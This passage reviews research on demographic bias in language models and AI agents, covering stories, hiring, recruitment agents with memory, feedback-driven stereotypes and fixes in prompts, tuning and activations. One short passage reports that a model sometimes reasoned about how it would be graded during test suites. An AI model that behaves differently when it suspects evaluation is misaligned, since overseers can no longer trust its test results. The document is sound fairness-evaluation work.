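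The scores involving names may be too high, because the researchers used the 50 most common names and V is biased upwards when a table has many cells and few people in each. If 1,000 profiles had those names, a table of 50 names and 18 occupations would give a V of about 0.22 even if the two were unrelated. Le Jeune and colleagues used a version of V that corrects for this, but the formula in the persona audit doesn't. Without the four pairs that involve names, the average still rises from 0.62 for GPT-4o to 0.85 for GPT-5, so the main finding holds.

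Some stereotypes can weaken even when the average rises. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the link between gender and social class weakened, and the share of nurses written as women fell from 98% to 86%. The link between ethnicity and occupation grew the most, from 0.80 to 1.37. Looking at one identity trait at a time can also hide patterns. Several models, including GPT-5, often gave bisexual men a lower-class background but spread gay and heterosexual men more evenly across classes.

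Other evidence also gives little reason to expect better models to write more fairly. Le Jeune and colleagues found no difference by model size, and models that users preferred on a public leaderboard tended to have somewhat more harmful associations (a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models). Masoudian and colleagues found that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family followed gender stereotypes more closely, though they tested only three sizes. The newest models in any of these studies date from early 2026.

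### Fiction about unequal societies

Fiction can depict an unequal society, perhaps in order to attack it, and this is a good defence of any single story. The defence is weaker when the same inequality appears across many stories whose setting the users left open.

Realism doesn't justify all of the patterns either. Le Jeune and colleagues asked raters separately whether each association was harmful and whether it was common in real life. Of the 50 associations rated most harmful, a majority of raters thought 26 were common, such as the link between low income and little education, and 18 were not, such as the link between finance and being Jewish. These ratings are the beliefs of people in one country, not statistics, but even by those beliefs, realism could justify only about half of the 50.

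The size of a pattern also matters. Shieh and colleagues argue that the bias in the stories they studied far exceeds real inequality. Their census figures support this for missing characters. They have no real grades to compare with for struggling students, but it's hard to believe that any gap in grades comes near 37 to one.

A count also cannot distinguish a story that criticizes inequality from one that takes it for granted, so someone has to read a sample. Shieh and colleagues complain that the stories they read attribute characters' difficulties to their foreignness or personality, and never to how other people treat them.

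A tester can also check the realism defence by asking for the same story set in a law firm in 1955, in one today and in one with no date. If the share of female partners changes with the date, the model is responding to the setting. If the share stays near the 1955 level in all three, the model is not depicting a particular society, so realism does not justify the low share.

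## Testing agents that know or assume who their user is

Ashley and Brian can type the same request for a fairy tale and get different stories because of their names. The tests described so far would miss this, because they vary the person an agent judges or writes about and leave the user anonymous. Many assistants have some information about their users. ChatGPT, for example, can store a user's name across conversations unless the user turns its memory off. An agent that shops or books travel for someone may have much more information, and may infer details it wasn't given.

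### Changing only the user's name

The ChatGPT study by Eloundou and colleagues shows how to run this kind of test on a chat assistant. The researchers replayed requests under different user names and had a judge model, GPT-4o, compare pairs of replies to the same request. They did not tell the judge which reply had gone to a man and which to a woman. They asked it whether giving the first reply to women and the second to men would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would.

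Checking for both stereotypes and reversed stereotypes helps separate bias from chance. A model may happen to write about a nurse for Ashley and a pilot for Brian. If names make no difference, it will write about a pilot for Ashley and a nurse for Brian just as often. A tester can therefore estimate the bias by subtracting the number of reversed stereotypes from the number of usual ones.

The subtraction also protects against the judge's mistakes, which matter a lot when bias is rare. Suppose one pair in 1,000 reflects a harmful stereotype, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. About 10 of every 11 flags will then be wrong. If the wrong flags point in each direction equally often, the subtraction cancels them out.

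*Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial ones. GPT-4o also found fewer harmful racial stereotypes than gender ones in ChatGPT's responses. ChatGPT may have stereotyped less by race, or GPT-4o may have been worse at noticing when it did.

The researchers sorted requests into 66 tasks and calculated a rate of harmful stereotypes for each. Stories had the highest rate. In stories, users with female-sounding names also got female protagonists more often. Fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names counted as harmful, and OpenAI points out that some users might welcome other differences. Counting all the differences is still useful, because someone who favours identical treatment might object to one that the judge did not rate as harmful.

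GPT-4o also analyzed real conversations and reported only the overall patterns, so the team could study real use without seeing the chats. An employer could audit an in-house assistant the same way.

### What developers report in 2026

OpenAI still includes the test in its system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a new model's tests. The April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 has a section on first-person fairness, and OpenAI explains the method in the later card for GPT-5.6.

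The test now follows a short script in which the user writes "Hi, I'm Ashley", the model greets her, and she makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". OpenAI uses more than 600 requests that produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini, an older model. GPT-4o again compares the replies to male and female names. OpenAI chose requests about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use.

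That estimate is rough. GPT-5.6 may do badly on different requests than GPT-4o-mini did, so the right factor could have changed. Choosing requests on which one model did badly also makes other models look better by comparison, since part of that model's bad result was probably chance. Adding a fresh sample of current requests would help with both problems.

Ordinary requests may also make an agent less likely to reason about how it will be graded. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, very rarely did this in simulations of ordinary use, but did it more often in some test suites.

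In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes "political even-handedness" as the lens through which it trains and evaluates Claude for bias. The bias section of one of its system cards covers political even-handedness, the BBQ questions and election integrity, but has no heading for tests that change the user's identity. Those topics matter, but good results on them wouldn't show whether Claude writes a worse cover letter for a user named Ashley than for one named Brian.

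### A search through everyday decisions

When an assistant acts for its user, a wrong assumption can waste time or money without appearing in any reply. An agent might book a flight with two stops because it assumes, from the user's background, that she wouldn't pay for a direct one. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, searched for assumptions like this across everyday life.

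The researchers started from the American Time Use Survey, which sorts Americans' daily activities into 17 categories. They paired each of 268 activities with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 pairings. For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The study covered six racial groups, three gender identities and five political positions, and a model wrote 20 personas for each group. Each persona described a person for GPT-5.4 to play, with a name, background, personality and preferences. GPT-5.4 then chose an action as each persona, and the researchers calculated the parity gap between the groups.

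The researchers tried to keep the scenarios from hinting at the trait under test. For example, they ruled out a choice between "exploring international foods" and "browsing local products" because it could link race with foreignness. Two researchers also tried to guess the trait from each scenario, and the team dropped 26 scenarios that revealed it.

They ended up with 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly, including some in every category. Groups often behaved similarly in unrelated situations:

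- **Very conservative personas** avoided digital tools. Only 25% completed the census online, while every persona in the other four political groups did.
- **Non-binary personas** sought privacy. All of them made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, and all of them walked to a quieter restroom farther away.
- **Native American and Pacific Islander personas** avoided apps, forms and institutions. In 20 scenarios, they chose formal channels 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas.

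The evidence for the Native American and Pacific Islander pattern is fairly weak. The pattern appeared in 15 of the 20 scenarios, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers had also looked at several kinds of choice, which made a chance result more likely. The evidence on non-binary personas is stronger. In 13 scenarios that offered more or less privacy, these personas chose the more private option 71% of the time with GPT-5.4, 74% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 77% with Qwen3.8-Max.

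Personas in the same group were often too alike. In 48.6% of the scenarios, all 20 personas in at least one group chose the same action. Even if each persona had a 90% chance of choosing an action, all 20 would choose it only 12% of the time. A simulation can therefore get a group's average roughly right and still portray its members as interchangeable.

The researchers re-ran 306 scenarios on Gemini and Qwen, and the order of the groups' choices matched GPT-5.4's in 92.8% and 94.1% of them, respectively. So the gaps are mostly not random. But it's less clear that each model would produce the same stereotypes on its own, because all three played the same personas. If the model that wrote the personas made more of the non-binary ones value privacy, any model that followed the descriptions closely would make similar choices. A tester could check this with matched pairs of personas that have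 the same personality and preferences but belong to different groups.

The atlas's figure of 506 out of 804 doesn't show how often agents are biased, because Alexander and colleagues deliberately searched for bias. When a scenario produced no significant gap, GPT-5.4 could replace it up to three times, using the previous result as feedback. Even if no scenario had a real gap, four attempts at the 5% level could produce about 150 significant results (804 × (1 − 0.95⁴)). The actual number of chance findings is probably much lower, given the results on the other models.

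The experiment also doesn't show what a commercial assistant would do. GPT-5.4 was given a person's race, gender or politics, impersonated that person and made a single choice between two actions. A commercial assistant acts on someone's behalf, often has to infer these traits, takes many steps and may have much more information about the person.

Anyone who copies the design should avoid comparing gap sizes across traits, because chance alone produces larger gaps among six racial groups than among three genders.

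### Which cases people want reviewed

A company could not investigate 506 cases in depth, so Alexander and colleagues asked 500 US adults to help set priorities. Participants saw two of the 306 cases at a time and chose which one more deserved a review for AI bias. They made 8,010 choices in total.

On repeated comparisons, participants chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin flips. That is about what would happen if people typically split 62 to 38. But their combined choices put 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below. Random choices would have put about 17 cases clearly above or below average.

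The highest-ranked case was about socializing before a job interview, and the lowest was about extending a child's bedtime reading. Participants prioritized higher-stakes decisions and cases in which a whole group had chosen the same action. They gave larger parity gaps higher priority only when the trait was political ideology. Ranking cases by parity gap alone would therefore miss much of what people care about.

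However, some participants accepted stereotypes they already believed. In one scenario, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem fearful, while another thought it was realistic. When male personas called caregivers more often than female personas did, a participant doubted the result, saying that women pay more attention to children's needs.

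Gender cases had the lowest priority overall, and the name tag case came 276th out of 306 even though every non-binary persona had made the same choice. Participants mentioned stereotyping or racism in 21% of comments on race cases, but in only 7% of comments on gender cases. The researchers recommend including people from the groups depicted and recording objections that the overall ranking would hide. A panel like this can draw attention to a case that experts have overlooked, but a low rank doesn't show that a case is harmless, because it only means that people thought other cases were more urgent.

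### Personas and the quality of the work

A persona can also change how well an agent does its job. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, had three models adopt 23 personas defined by gender, race or origin, religion, or profession. Each model then did household chores in a simulated home, shopped online, played a card game, ran computer commands and queried databases. None of the personas was relevant to the tasks.

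The largest drop was 26.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 in the card game without a persona and 45.0 as someone from Africa, a relative fall of 37%. That number looks like clear evidence of racial bias until it appears alongside the other card-game scores:

| Model | No persona | Black | White | From Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 65.6 | 77.0 | 45.0 |
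| Qwen3-235B | 61.7 | 45.8 | 37.9 | 45.5 |

With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, the white persona did worst of the three. All six racial and geographic personas in the study lowered these two models' scores, so some of the loss probably came from adding a persona at all. The version without a persona left out the whole opening exchange, so comparing against it can't separate the effect of playing any persona from the effect of that persona's race. A tester should add a neutral control, such as "From now on, you are a person", and compare every group with it.

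The effects of religion were inconsistent too. A Christian persona reduced DeepSeek-V3's card-game score to 48.5 but slightly improved GPT-4o-mini's.

Results on computer commands and databases were steadier, usually within 2 to 5 points. In the household tasks, GPT-4o-mini did worse with a male persona and better with a female one, which fits a stereotype. But the household scores seem to come from about 50 tasks, since all those in the detailed results for race and origin are even percentages. If so, the male persona, which scored 88% of the original 52, would have completed three fewer tasks. Cao, Sun and Yue report no significance tests, and all three models are now old.

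The study therefore supports the conclusion that irrelevant personas can make an agent less reliable, in ways that differ between models. This conclusion is narrower than the headline figure suggests, but it is a good reason not to give an agent a demographic identity that its job doesn't require. The study isn't evidence that agents do worse work for African users, because the persona described the agent, not the user.

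### What an agent remembers

Memory can turn a guess about a user into something the agent treats as a fact. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that infers "likely low income" once and carries that inference into every later interaction. The user can't correct the mistake through an ordinary request to amend records, because no record ever contained it.

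Remembered details can also affect answers that shouldn't depend on the user. *The Personalization Trap* paired identical emotional scenarios with different user profiles. Several high-performing models interpreted the emotions more accurately when the profile described an advantaged user. The researchers had checked that the right interpretation was the same for everyone, so tailoring the answer to the user can't justify the difference.

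An agent's memory of its user can also harm other people. In *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025) simulated a recruitment agent that remembered which candidates each recruiter had shortlisted. The agent used this memory to write a job description, searched a pool of biographies for the 20 closest matches, and reordered them to suit the recruiter.

The researchers then estimated how much of a reader's attention would go to men, giving more weight to higher places. Under their formula, the first of the 20 candidates gets about 14% of the attention and the last about 3%. These are men's shares in several versions of the agent:

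| Version of the agent | Recruiter had picked men | Recruiter had picked women |
|---|---|---|
| Ten men and ten women, before reordering | 53% | 52% |
| Ten men and ten women, after reordering | 58% | 40% |
| Search using memory, without gender in the query, after reordering | 68% | 30% |
| Search using memory, with gender in the query, after reordering | 69% | 21% |
| Search using memory, with explicit gender markers removed, after reordering | 56% | 40% |

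The versions with ten men and ten women provide the clearest evidence. Both sets of recruiters started with nearly the same balance, and the agent then moved men up for recruiters who had picked men and down for those who had picked women.

Occupation probably explains part of the larger gaps. The simulated recruiters' earlier choices followed the gender mix of each profession, so those who had picked men were more often hiring for male-dominated jobs. A search that ignored memory still gave men 83% of the attention for these recruiters and 61% for the others. A cleaner test would give the same vacancy to two copies of the agent whose memories differ only in the gender of the candidates picked earlier.

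The agent also mentioned a preference for men or women in 60.5% of the search instructions it wrote, apparently inferring the preference from the recruiter's earlier choices. Any employer with access to the agent's logs could easily search the instructions for such mentions, but this won't catch everything. After Gharat and colleagues removed explicit gender markers, the biographies still contained words such as "actress" and "husband". In discussing a similar hiring agent, *Memories That Discriminate* points out that a model can interpret a memory in a biased way even when the memory contains no openly stereotyped phrase.

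Personalization made the top candidates more similar to those recruiters had picked before, raising the average similarity from 0.41 to 0.52. But the agent scores higher on this measure when it repeats a recruiter's habits, including biased ones, so the increase doesn't show that the candidates were better.

### Dividing work among labelled workers

Agents that manage projects also assign work to people or other agents. A basic test is to give several workers identical records, rotate their labels, and count how often each label gets the more desirable tasks.

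That test would miss a bias that develops while the agent works. SocialTalent's *AI Doesn't Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones* describes a simulation by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago, in which a language model acted as a job consultant in an invented city. After one bad outcome with an applicant from a group called the Aima, the model began steering other Aima applicants away from medicine and towards lower-status work. Because the Aima are fictional, the model can't have learned a stereotype about them in training.

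This can happen whenever an agent learns only from the results of its own assignments. Suppose that 80% of applicants from every group would succeed in medicine, and that the agent stops sending a group there if the first member fails. Each group then has a 20% chance of losing access to medicine through bad luck. The agent can't correct the mistake, because it gets no more results from that group. If it stopped only when the first three members all failed, the chance would fall to 0.8%, but there would be more failed placements.

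To test whether an agent overreacts to one group's early failure, an evaluator can run many simulated histories in which all groups are equally able, and choose at random which group fails first. If that group is still getting fewer good assignments 50 rounds later, the agent has overreacted. The evaluator can use invented group labels to test whether the agent creates new stereotypes, and familiar ones, such as men's and women's names, to test whether it gives up on some groups sooner than on others. The evidence so far is thin, because one simulation, as described by a company that trains recruiters, can't establish how often agents would overreact in this way in a real workplace.

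### How small assumptions could add up

A user may never notice a biased choice in a single errand, but a personal agent might make hundreds of such choices. Alexander and colleagues imagine an agent that assumes a Native American user prefers informal channels. It phones a clinic instead of booking online, texts a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, and speaks to a police officer instead of opening a numbered case. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the user with fewer records to support a later refund, appeal or complaint.

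Suppose that agents acting for real users had the same gap as the personas in the atlas, choosing formal channels 39.9% of the time for one group and 57.4% for another. After 20 errands, a user in the first group would have about eight formal records, and a user in the second would have 11 or 12. The relative difference grows when a user needs several records at once. If a complaint depended on records from three particular errands, 6% of users in the first group would have all three (0.399³), compared with 19% in the second (0.574³).

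These figures probably overstate the problem, since the researchers kept scenarios because they showed gaps. The figures are also calculated as if every choice were independent, which wouldn't be true of an agent with memory. An agent that noted "prefers phone calls" after one guess might then phone that user every time. Some users would then have almost no records and others plenty, even if the average stayed the same. But a user who corrected the agent once might fix the problem permanently.

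No one appears to have measured this build-up in a deployed personal agent. Alexander and colleagues leave it to future research, and Gharat and colleagues followed bias through the stages of a single search rather than over months of use. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) addresses the part of the problem that arises in memory, including stored claims such as the claim that mental flexibility declines steadily with age.

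A direct test would give an agent a simulated month of errands for matched users who differ only in a demographic signal. The tester would run the month once with memory on and once with memory wiped after every errand, then compare the total money spent, hours lost and records kept for each user. A larger gap between demographic groups with memory on would suggest that remembered assumptions were widening it. The sample size is the number of users, not errands, because one early guess can affect everything the agent later does for the same person.

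Some simulated users should also state a preference that contradicts the stereotype. If a very conservative user asks for everything online and the agent keeps mailing paper forms, it has failed the user whichever standard of fairness the tester prefers.

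## Finding where the bias comes from

A tester who finds a gap needs to know its source, because each source calls for a different remedy. If a model favours whichever résumé comes first, shuffling the list will help and retraining the model would waste money. The usual method is to change one thing at a time and see whether the gap goes away:

| Change | If the gap disappears, the likely source is |
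|---|---|
| Remove names and other demographic signals | The model's response to those signals |
| Swap the order of the candidates | Position in the prompt |
| Strip out company details and other background | Something in the prompt around the application |
| Use the base model, which has learned only to predict text | Tuning, the later training on example answers and ratings |
| Cancel the difference between groups in the model's internal activations | What the model infers about each group |
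| Restart the agent without its history | Feedback or memories from earlier use |

Using the base model and changing activations both require access to the model's weights, so an employer renting a closed model can't do either. Anyone can make the other four changes.

Each comparison can show only part of where a bias comes from. Rozado's test with neutral labels, for example, showed that names triggered the preference for women, but not where the models learned it. If a gap remains after names are removed, the wording may still reveal gender, or the applicants may differ in their qualifications. A model's preference for its own writing can also look like demographic bias if groups use different writing tools.

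A tester who strips out background should keep the applicant's qualifications, because removing too much can create a gap in how the model treats different groups. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found that models treated women, Black candidates and disabled candidates less favourably when a résumé listed no work experience. A model's own explanation can't replace these comparisons, because its written reasoning may not mention race or gender even when a name has changed the decision.

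### What the training text explains

Models learn from text in which most nurses are women and most engineers are men, so this text is an obvious possible source of stereotypes about jobs, though much of the evidence is only correlational. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) tested several mid-sized open models on 332,044 real job advertisements. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Women got fewer callbacks in male-dominated occupations and more in female-dominated ones, and the recommendations followed gender stereotypes in the wording of the advertisements. These results are consistent with models learning stereotypes from their training text, but the models might also have learned them in tuning.

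Following a model through its training gives better evidence. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) covers more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points), including those from models with ten random starting points and 25 mixtures of training text. Biases appeared very early in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and changed little overall afterwards. The researchers also copied activations between models and found that tuning mostly preserved the internal patterns behind the biases.

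This timing rules out tuning as the origin of those biases, but it doesn't show which texts are responsible. To show that articles about male engineers cause a preference for male engineers, researchers would have to train the same model twice, changing only those articles.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping the finetuning data between base models. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same finetuning data, which suggests that pretraining is the main source of bias. However, the researchers studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, and demographic biases may not follow the same pattern.

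### Whether tuning created the newer preferences

Comparing base models with their tuned versions is the best way to test whether developers overcorrected for bias and so created a preference for women and Black candidates.

Wang, Shen and Thaler did this for ten tuned models. They created résumés for 177 US occupations that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status, and had each model choose between two candidates 70,800 times. They report that tuning increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and worsened the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages sound enormous because the effects in the base models were tiny. Their estimates imply the following chances of beating an otherwise identical candidate:

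| Candidate | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Woman against a man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black candidate against a white candidate | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled candidate against a non-disabled candidate | 49.1% | 47.8% |

The base models also barely responded to qualifications. Tuning multiplied the weight on qualifications by about 3.4 to 4.5, compared with about 5 for gender and race and 2.5 for disability. Much of the apparent amplification could therefore come from tuned models choosing less randomly, which makes a slight existing preference easier to see. The disability penalty shrank relative to the weight on qualifications.

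Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found less support for overcorrection. Like the other study, they compared ten pairs of base and tuned models, but theirs came from ten developers rather than three. They signalled race and gender through names, and age through graduation dates. Tuning raised callback rates by about 1.5 percentage points for Black applicants and 1.1 for women.

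A few models account for much of the racial and gender shifts. Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the racial shift was close to zero. The base versions of those two models had penalized Black applicants by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and tuning removed nearly all of the penalty. Tuning them therefore seems to have corrected a bias rather than created the opposite one. Without Nemotron Nano 3, the shift towards women fell to 0.5 points, though it remained statistically significant.

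The most consistent change was against older applicants. Tuning lowered their callback rate by 3.6 points relative to younger ones, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. Granite 4 went from no age gap to a gap of 10 points. Checkpoints of the Olmo model suggest that the change came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This stage also improved the model's matching of applicants to jobs more than any other. Developers are unlikely to have meant to penalize older workers, so tuning can probably create biases by accident.

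Tuning also made the models agree more. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Bone and colleagues attribute most of this rise to agreement about qualifications, but the share was higher among older applicants (20.1%) than younger ones (14.5%).

Tuning can also change the gender of characters in stories. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) follows Olmo 3 through three stages of tuning. The researchers asked for stories about workers, giving each worker's job and education but not their gender. Every stage made the model more likely to write the worker as a woman. The last stage rewards answers that can be checked, such as solutions to maths problems, so part of the shift may be a side effect of training that had nothing to do with gender. When the prompt did state the worker's gender,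 tuning added more variety to stories about men than to stories about women, a difference that a tester would miss by only counting female characters.

There is little evidence about the anti-bias examples themselves. Wang, Shen and Thaler examined 110,295 safety examples in Olmo 3's tuning data. Conversations advocating equality for disabled people were 34% less common than those advocating gender equality, and 40% less common than those advocating racial equality. This is consistent with the idea that such examples help the groups they mention, but the data cover only one model and three groups. There were also more examples advocating racial equality than gender equality, yet women had the larger advantage across the tuned models.

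Gao and colleagues also note that the models in their audit that favoured Black names tended to favour women. They think a common effect of tuning may explain both. But Meta's Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3 points, while its larger Llama 3.3 70B had no significant racial gap. A developer's general policy on bias can't fully explain that difference.

Tuning clearly changes some models' hiring decisions, but it's still a guess that efforts to reduce bias caused the change. None of these studies tested this directly by tuning the same base model twice, once with the anti-bias examples and once without them.

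### Reading what a model infers about a person

A model might encode a stereotype that doesn't show in its answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such stereotypes in three small models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

While a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Fuentes and Mueller recorded the average activations for sentences in which users described themselves as experts, then subtracted the average for sentences by self-described beginners. The result, *e*, is a direction that runs from "beginner" to "expert". They could then measure how far the activations for any new prompt, *h*, lay in that direction:

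expertise score = (h · e) / |e|

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If e = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. This measurement is a simple probe, a tool for reading information from a model's activations. As a check, the researchers confirmed that adults scored higher than children and that users with a relevant job mostly scored higher than those with an irrelevant one.

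A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the models used it, the researchers steered them by adding a multiple of *e* to their activations as they ran. Steering towards expertise made the models' answers to work questions more complex. In a hiring test with 111 résumés for an IT job, it raised Gemma 2 2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering the other way lowered the rate to 24.8%.

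Fuentes and Mueller conclude that demographic details can change a model's estimate of a person's expertise even when its behaviour looks unbiased, so behavioural tests underestimate bias. For example, Gemma 2 2B gave white and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users, but the complexity of the models' answers barely changed with race or gender. The direction of the differences varied between models. Contrary to the usual stereotype, Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

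The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. According to a caption in the paper, the differences by gender and race were not significant, which is hard to reconcile with the main text. The evidence is stronger for income, which affected both the expertise scores and the answers. In the hiring test, Llama 3 8B often gave higher expertise scores to the applicants it rejected, so it must have based its decisions on something else.

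Steering also shows only that a large shift in the expertise score can change a decision, not that the much smaller differences between groups do. A better test would shift each applicant's score by exactly as much as changing the name does. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly between groups, so the expertise scores had no gap to explain in this test. A hidden difference in scores is still worth investigating because it might affect decisions under another prompt.

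Wang, Shen and Thaler changed one demographic label on a résumé and calculated how far the resulting change in activations pushed the model towards choosing that candidate. By the last layer of Olmo 3 32B, tuning had shifted this push in favour of women and Black candidates and slightly against disabled candidates. These shifts match the hiring results, but the match is not strong independent evidence because the last layer's activations almost determine the answer.

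### Stereotypes that form through feedback

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; revised July 2026) describes the simulation in which a model developed a bias against the fictional Aima. The researchers adapted a game that psychologists had designed for people.

The model plays a hiring consultant in Toma City, whose residents come from four villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It fills 40 positions, one at a time, from 20 occupations of four types. For each position, one person from each village applies, and the model gets no other information about them. It earns a point if the person it recommends turns out to be a good fit. In the main version, everyone has a 90% chance of success in every job.

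Suppose that ten of the positions are for doctors, teachers and similar professionals. The model first recommends an Aima applicant, who happens to fail. It then tries a Tufa applicant, who succeeds, so it recommends Tufa applicants for the other eight positions, and seven of them succeed. These are its results:

| Group | Recommended | Succeeded | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufa | 9 | 8 | 90% |
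| Aima | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Reku | 0 | – | 90% |
| Weki | 0 | – | 90% |

The model now has apparent evidence that Tufa people make good doctors and Aima people don't. It has explored too little, but this doesn't lower its score, because recommending Tufa applicants earns as many points on average as any other choice. This can happen even without an early failure, because the first applicant succeeds nine times out of ten, and a model that repeats every success will never try the other three groups.

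The researchers tested this explanation by lowering everyone's chance of success to 10%. Most first choices then failed, so the models tried more groups and segregated them less.

Wu and colleagues measure segregation on a scale from 0, when each group's jobs are spread evenly across the four types, to 2, when each group does only one type of job. Models scored 65% higher than people did, according to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*. The human scores came from 200 participants in the original game. Yildirim (2026) reports in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* that the researchers tested 15 models and that OpenAI's o3 segregated the groups most. The newest models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Within a model family, newer and larger models tended to do worse. The researchers suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions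 from past results, which is a disadvantage when those results are mostly luck.

The game encourages generalizing about groups. The researchers tell the model that jobs may require different skills, and the only information it gets about each applicant is their village. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced the segregation score by an average of 0.70, and adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. But the researchers assigned age and education at random, so some models may have begun to generalize about those instead.

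To check whether the models started with opinions about the villages, Wu and colleagues restarted the game for every decision. Across 400 decisions for each combination of model and prompt, the segregation scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. In full games, where the models worked as agents with a tool for assigning jobs, GPT-4o scored 1.11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.42. Some models may have had slight initial preferences, but these were far too small to explain the full-game scores.

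Running the full game many times also helps to separate stereotypes the model forms during the game from those it learned in training. GPT-4o and Gemini again segregated applicants heavily when the groups were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian and the jobs were ones associated with each group. The same groups tended to get the same jobs in every run, which points to stereotypes from training. With the invented groups, the pattern varied much more between runs. A tester can check a real agent the same way by restarting it several times. If the same group loses out after every restart, the bias probably existed before the agent began work. If the losing group keeps changing, the agent is probably learning from chance results.

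Models were no better at finding real differences between groups. In another version of the experiment, each group was best at one type of job, with success rates from 75% to 90%. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Forty positions allow only two or three attempts per group in each type of job, which is too few for anyone to learn much, but doubling the number didn't help.

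The most effective remedy was to reward variety with a bonus of 1 / (1 + n) points for each recommendation, where *n* is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already recommended for that type of job. Recommending the first Aima professional therefore adds 1 point, the second 0.5 and the third 0.33. With this bonus, every model except Gemini segregated the groups less than random assignment would, and less than people offered the same bonus did. Asking models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, had a smaller and less reliable effect.

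The bonus has a drawback if groups really do differ in the jobs they do well, perhaps because of their education. When Wu and colleagues made each group best suited to a different type of job, the bonus discouraged correct choices and so lowered the success rate. An employer would have to decide whether to use it without knowing whether the groups differed in this way.

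## Telling the model to be fair, and editing what it represents

The easiest remedy for biased decisions is to tell the model in the prompt not to discriminate. Anyone can do this, including an employer who uses a closed model and can't modify it. In early tests, this instruction nearly solved the problem.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), researchers at Anthropic, tested Claude 2.0 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model write 70 short scenarios, each ending in a yes-or-no question, such as whether to make someone a job offer. They then filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which produced 9,450 prompts. When the prompt didn't warn against discrimination, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people of colour over white men, and was less likely to say yes to people over 60.

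The researchers measured these differences in log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of a yes. A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of 1 is the difference between a 50% and a 73% chance of a yes. Two additions to the prompt were especially effective. One told the model that discrimination was illegal. The other said the demographic details were included because of a technical quirk and asked the model to imagine the profile without them. Each reduced the average score to about 0.15, equivalent to the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance.

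A model could also score zero by giving everyone the same answer, so Tamkin and colleagues checked whether the new decisions still resembled the original ones and found a correlation of about 0.92. They mostly tested one-paragraph descriptions and warned that longer documents, such as résumés, might give different results.

### Company details and the return of bias

Karvonen and Marks (2025) put this to the test in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, released in June 2025. They took real résumés from IT workers, added names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

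- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a stronger warning from Tamkin and colleagues, which forbids favouring disadvantaged groups as well as harming them
- a request to check for hidden assumptions
- a long statement on equal opportunity, which warns that a model with good intentions might still favour one group

With a plain prompt, racial gaps averaged 2 percentage points or less in every model. The researchers then added a company's name, the job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the average racial gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 points to more than 11, in favour of Black candidates. This table gives the gap in favour of Black candidates, in percentage points, for each instruction:

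| Model | Legal reminder | Stronger warning | Check assumptions | Long statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
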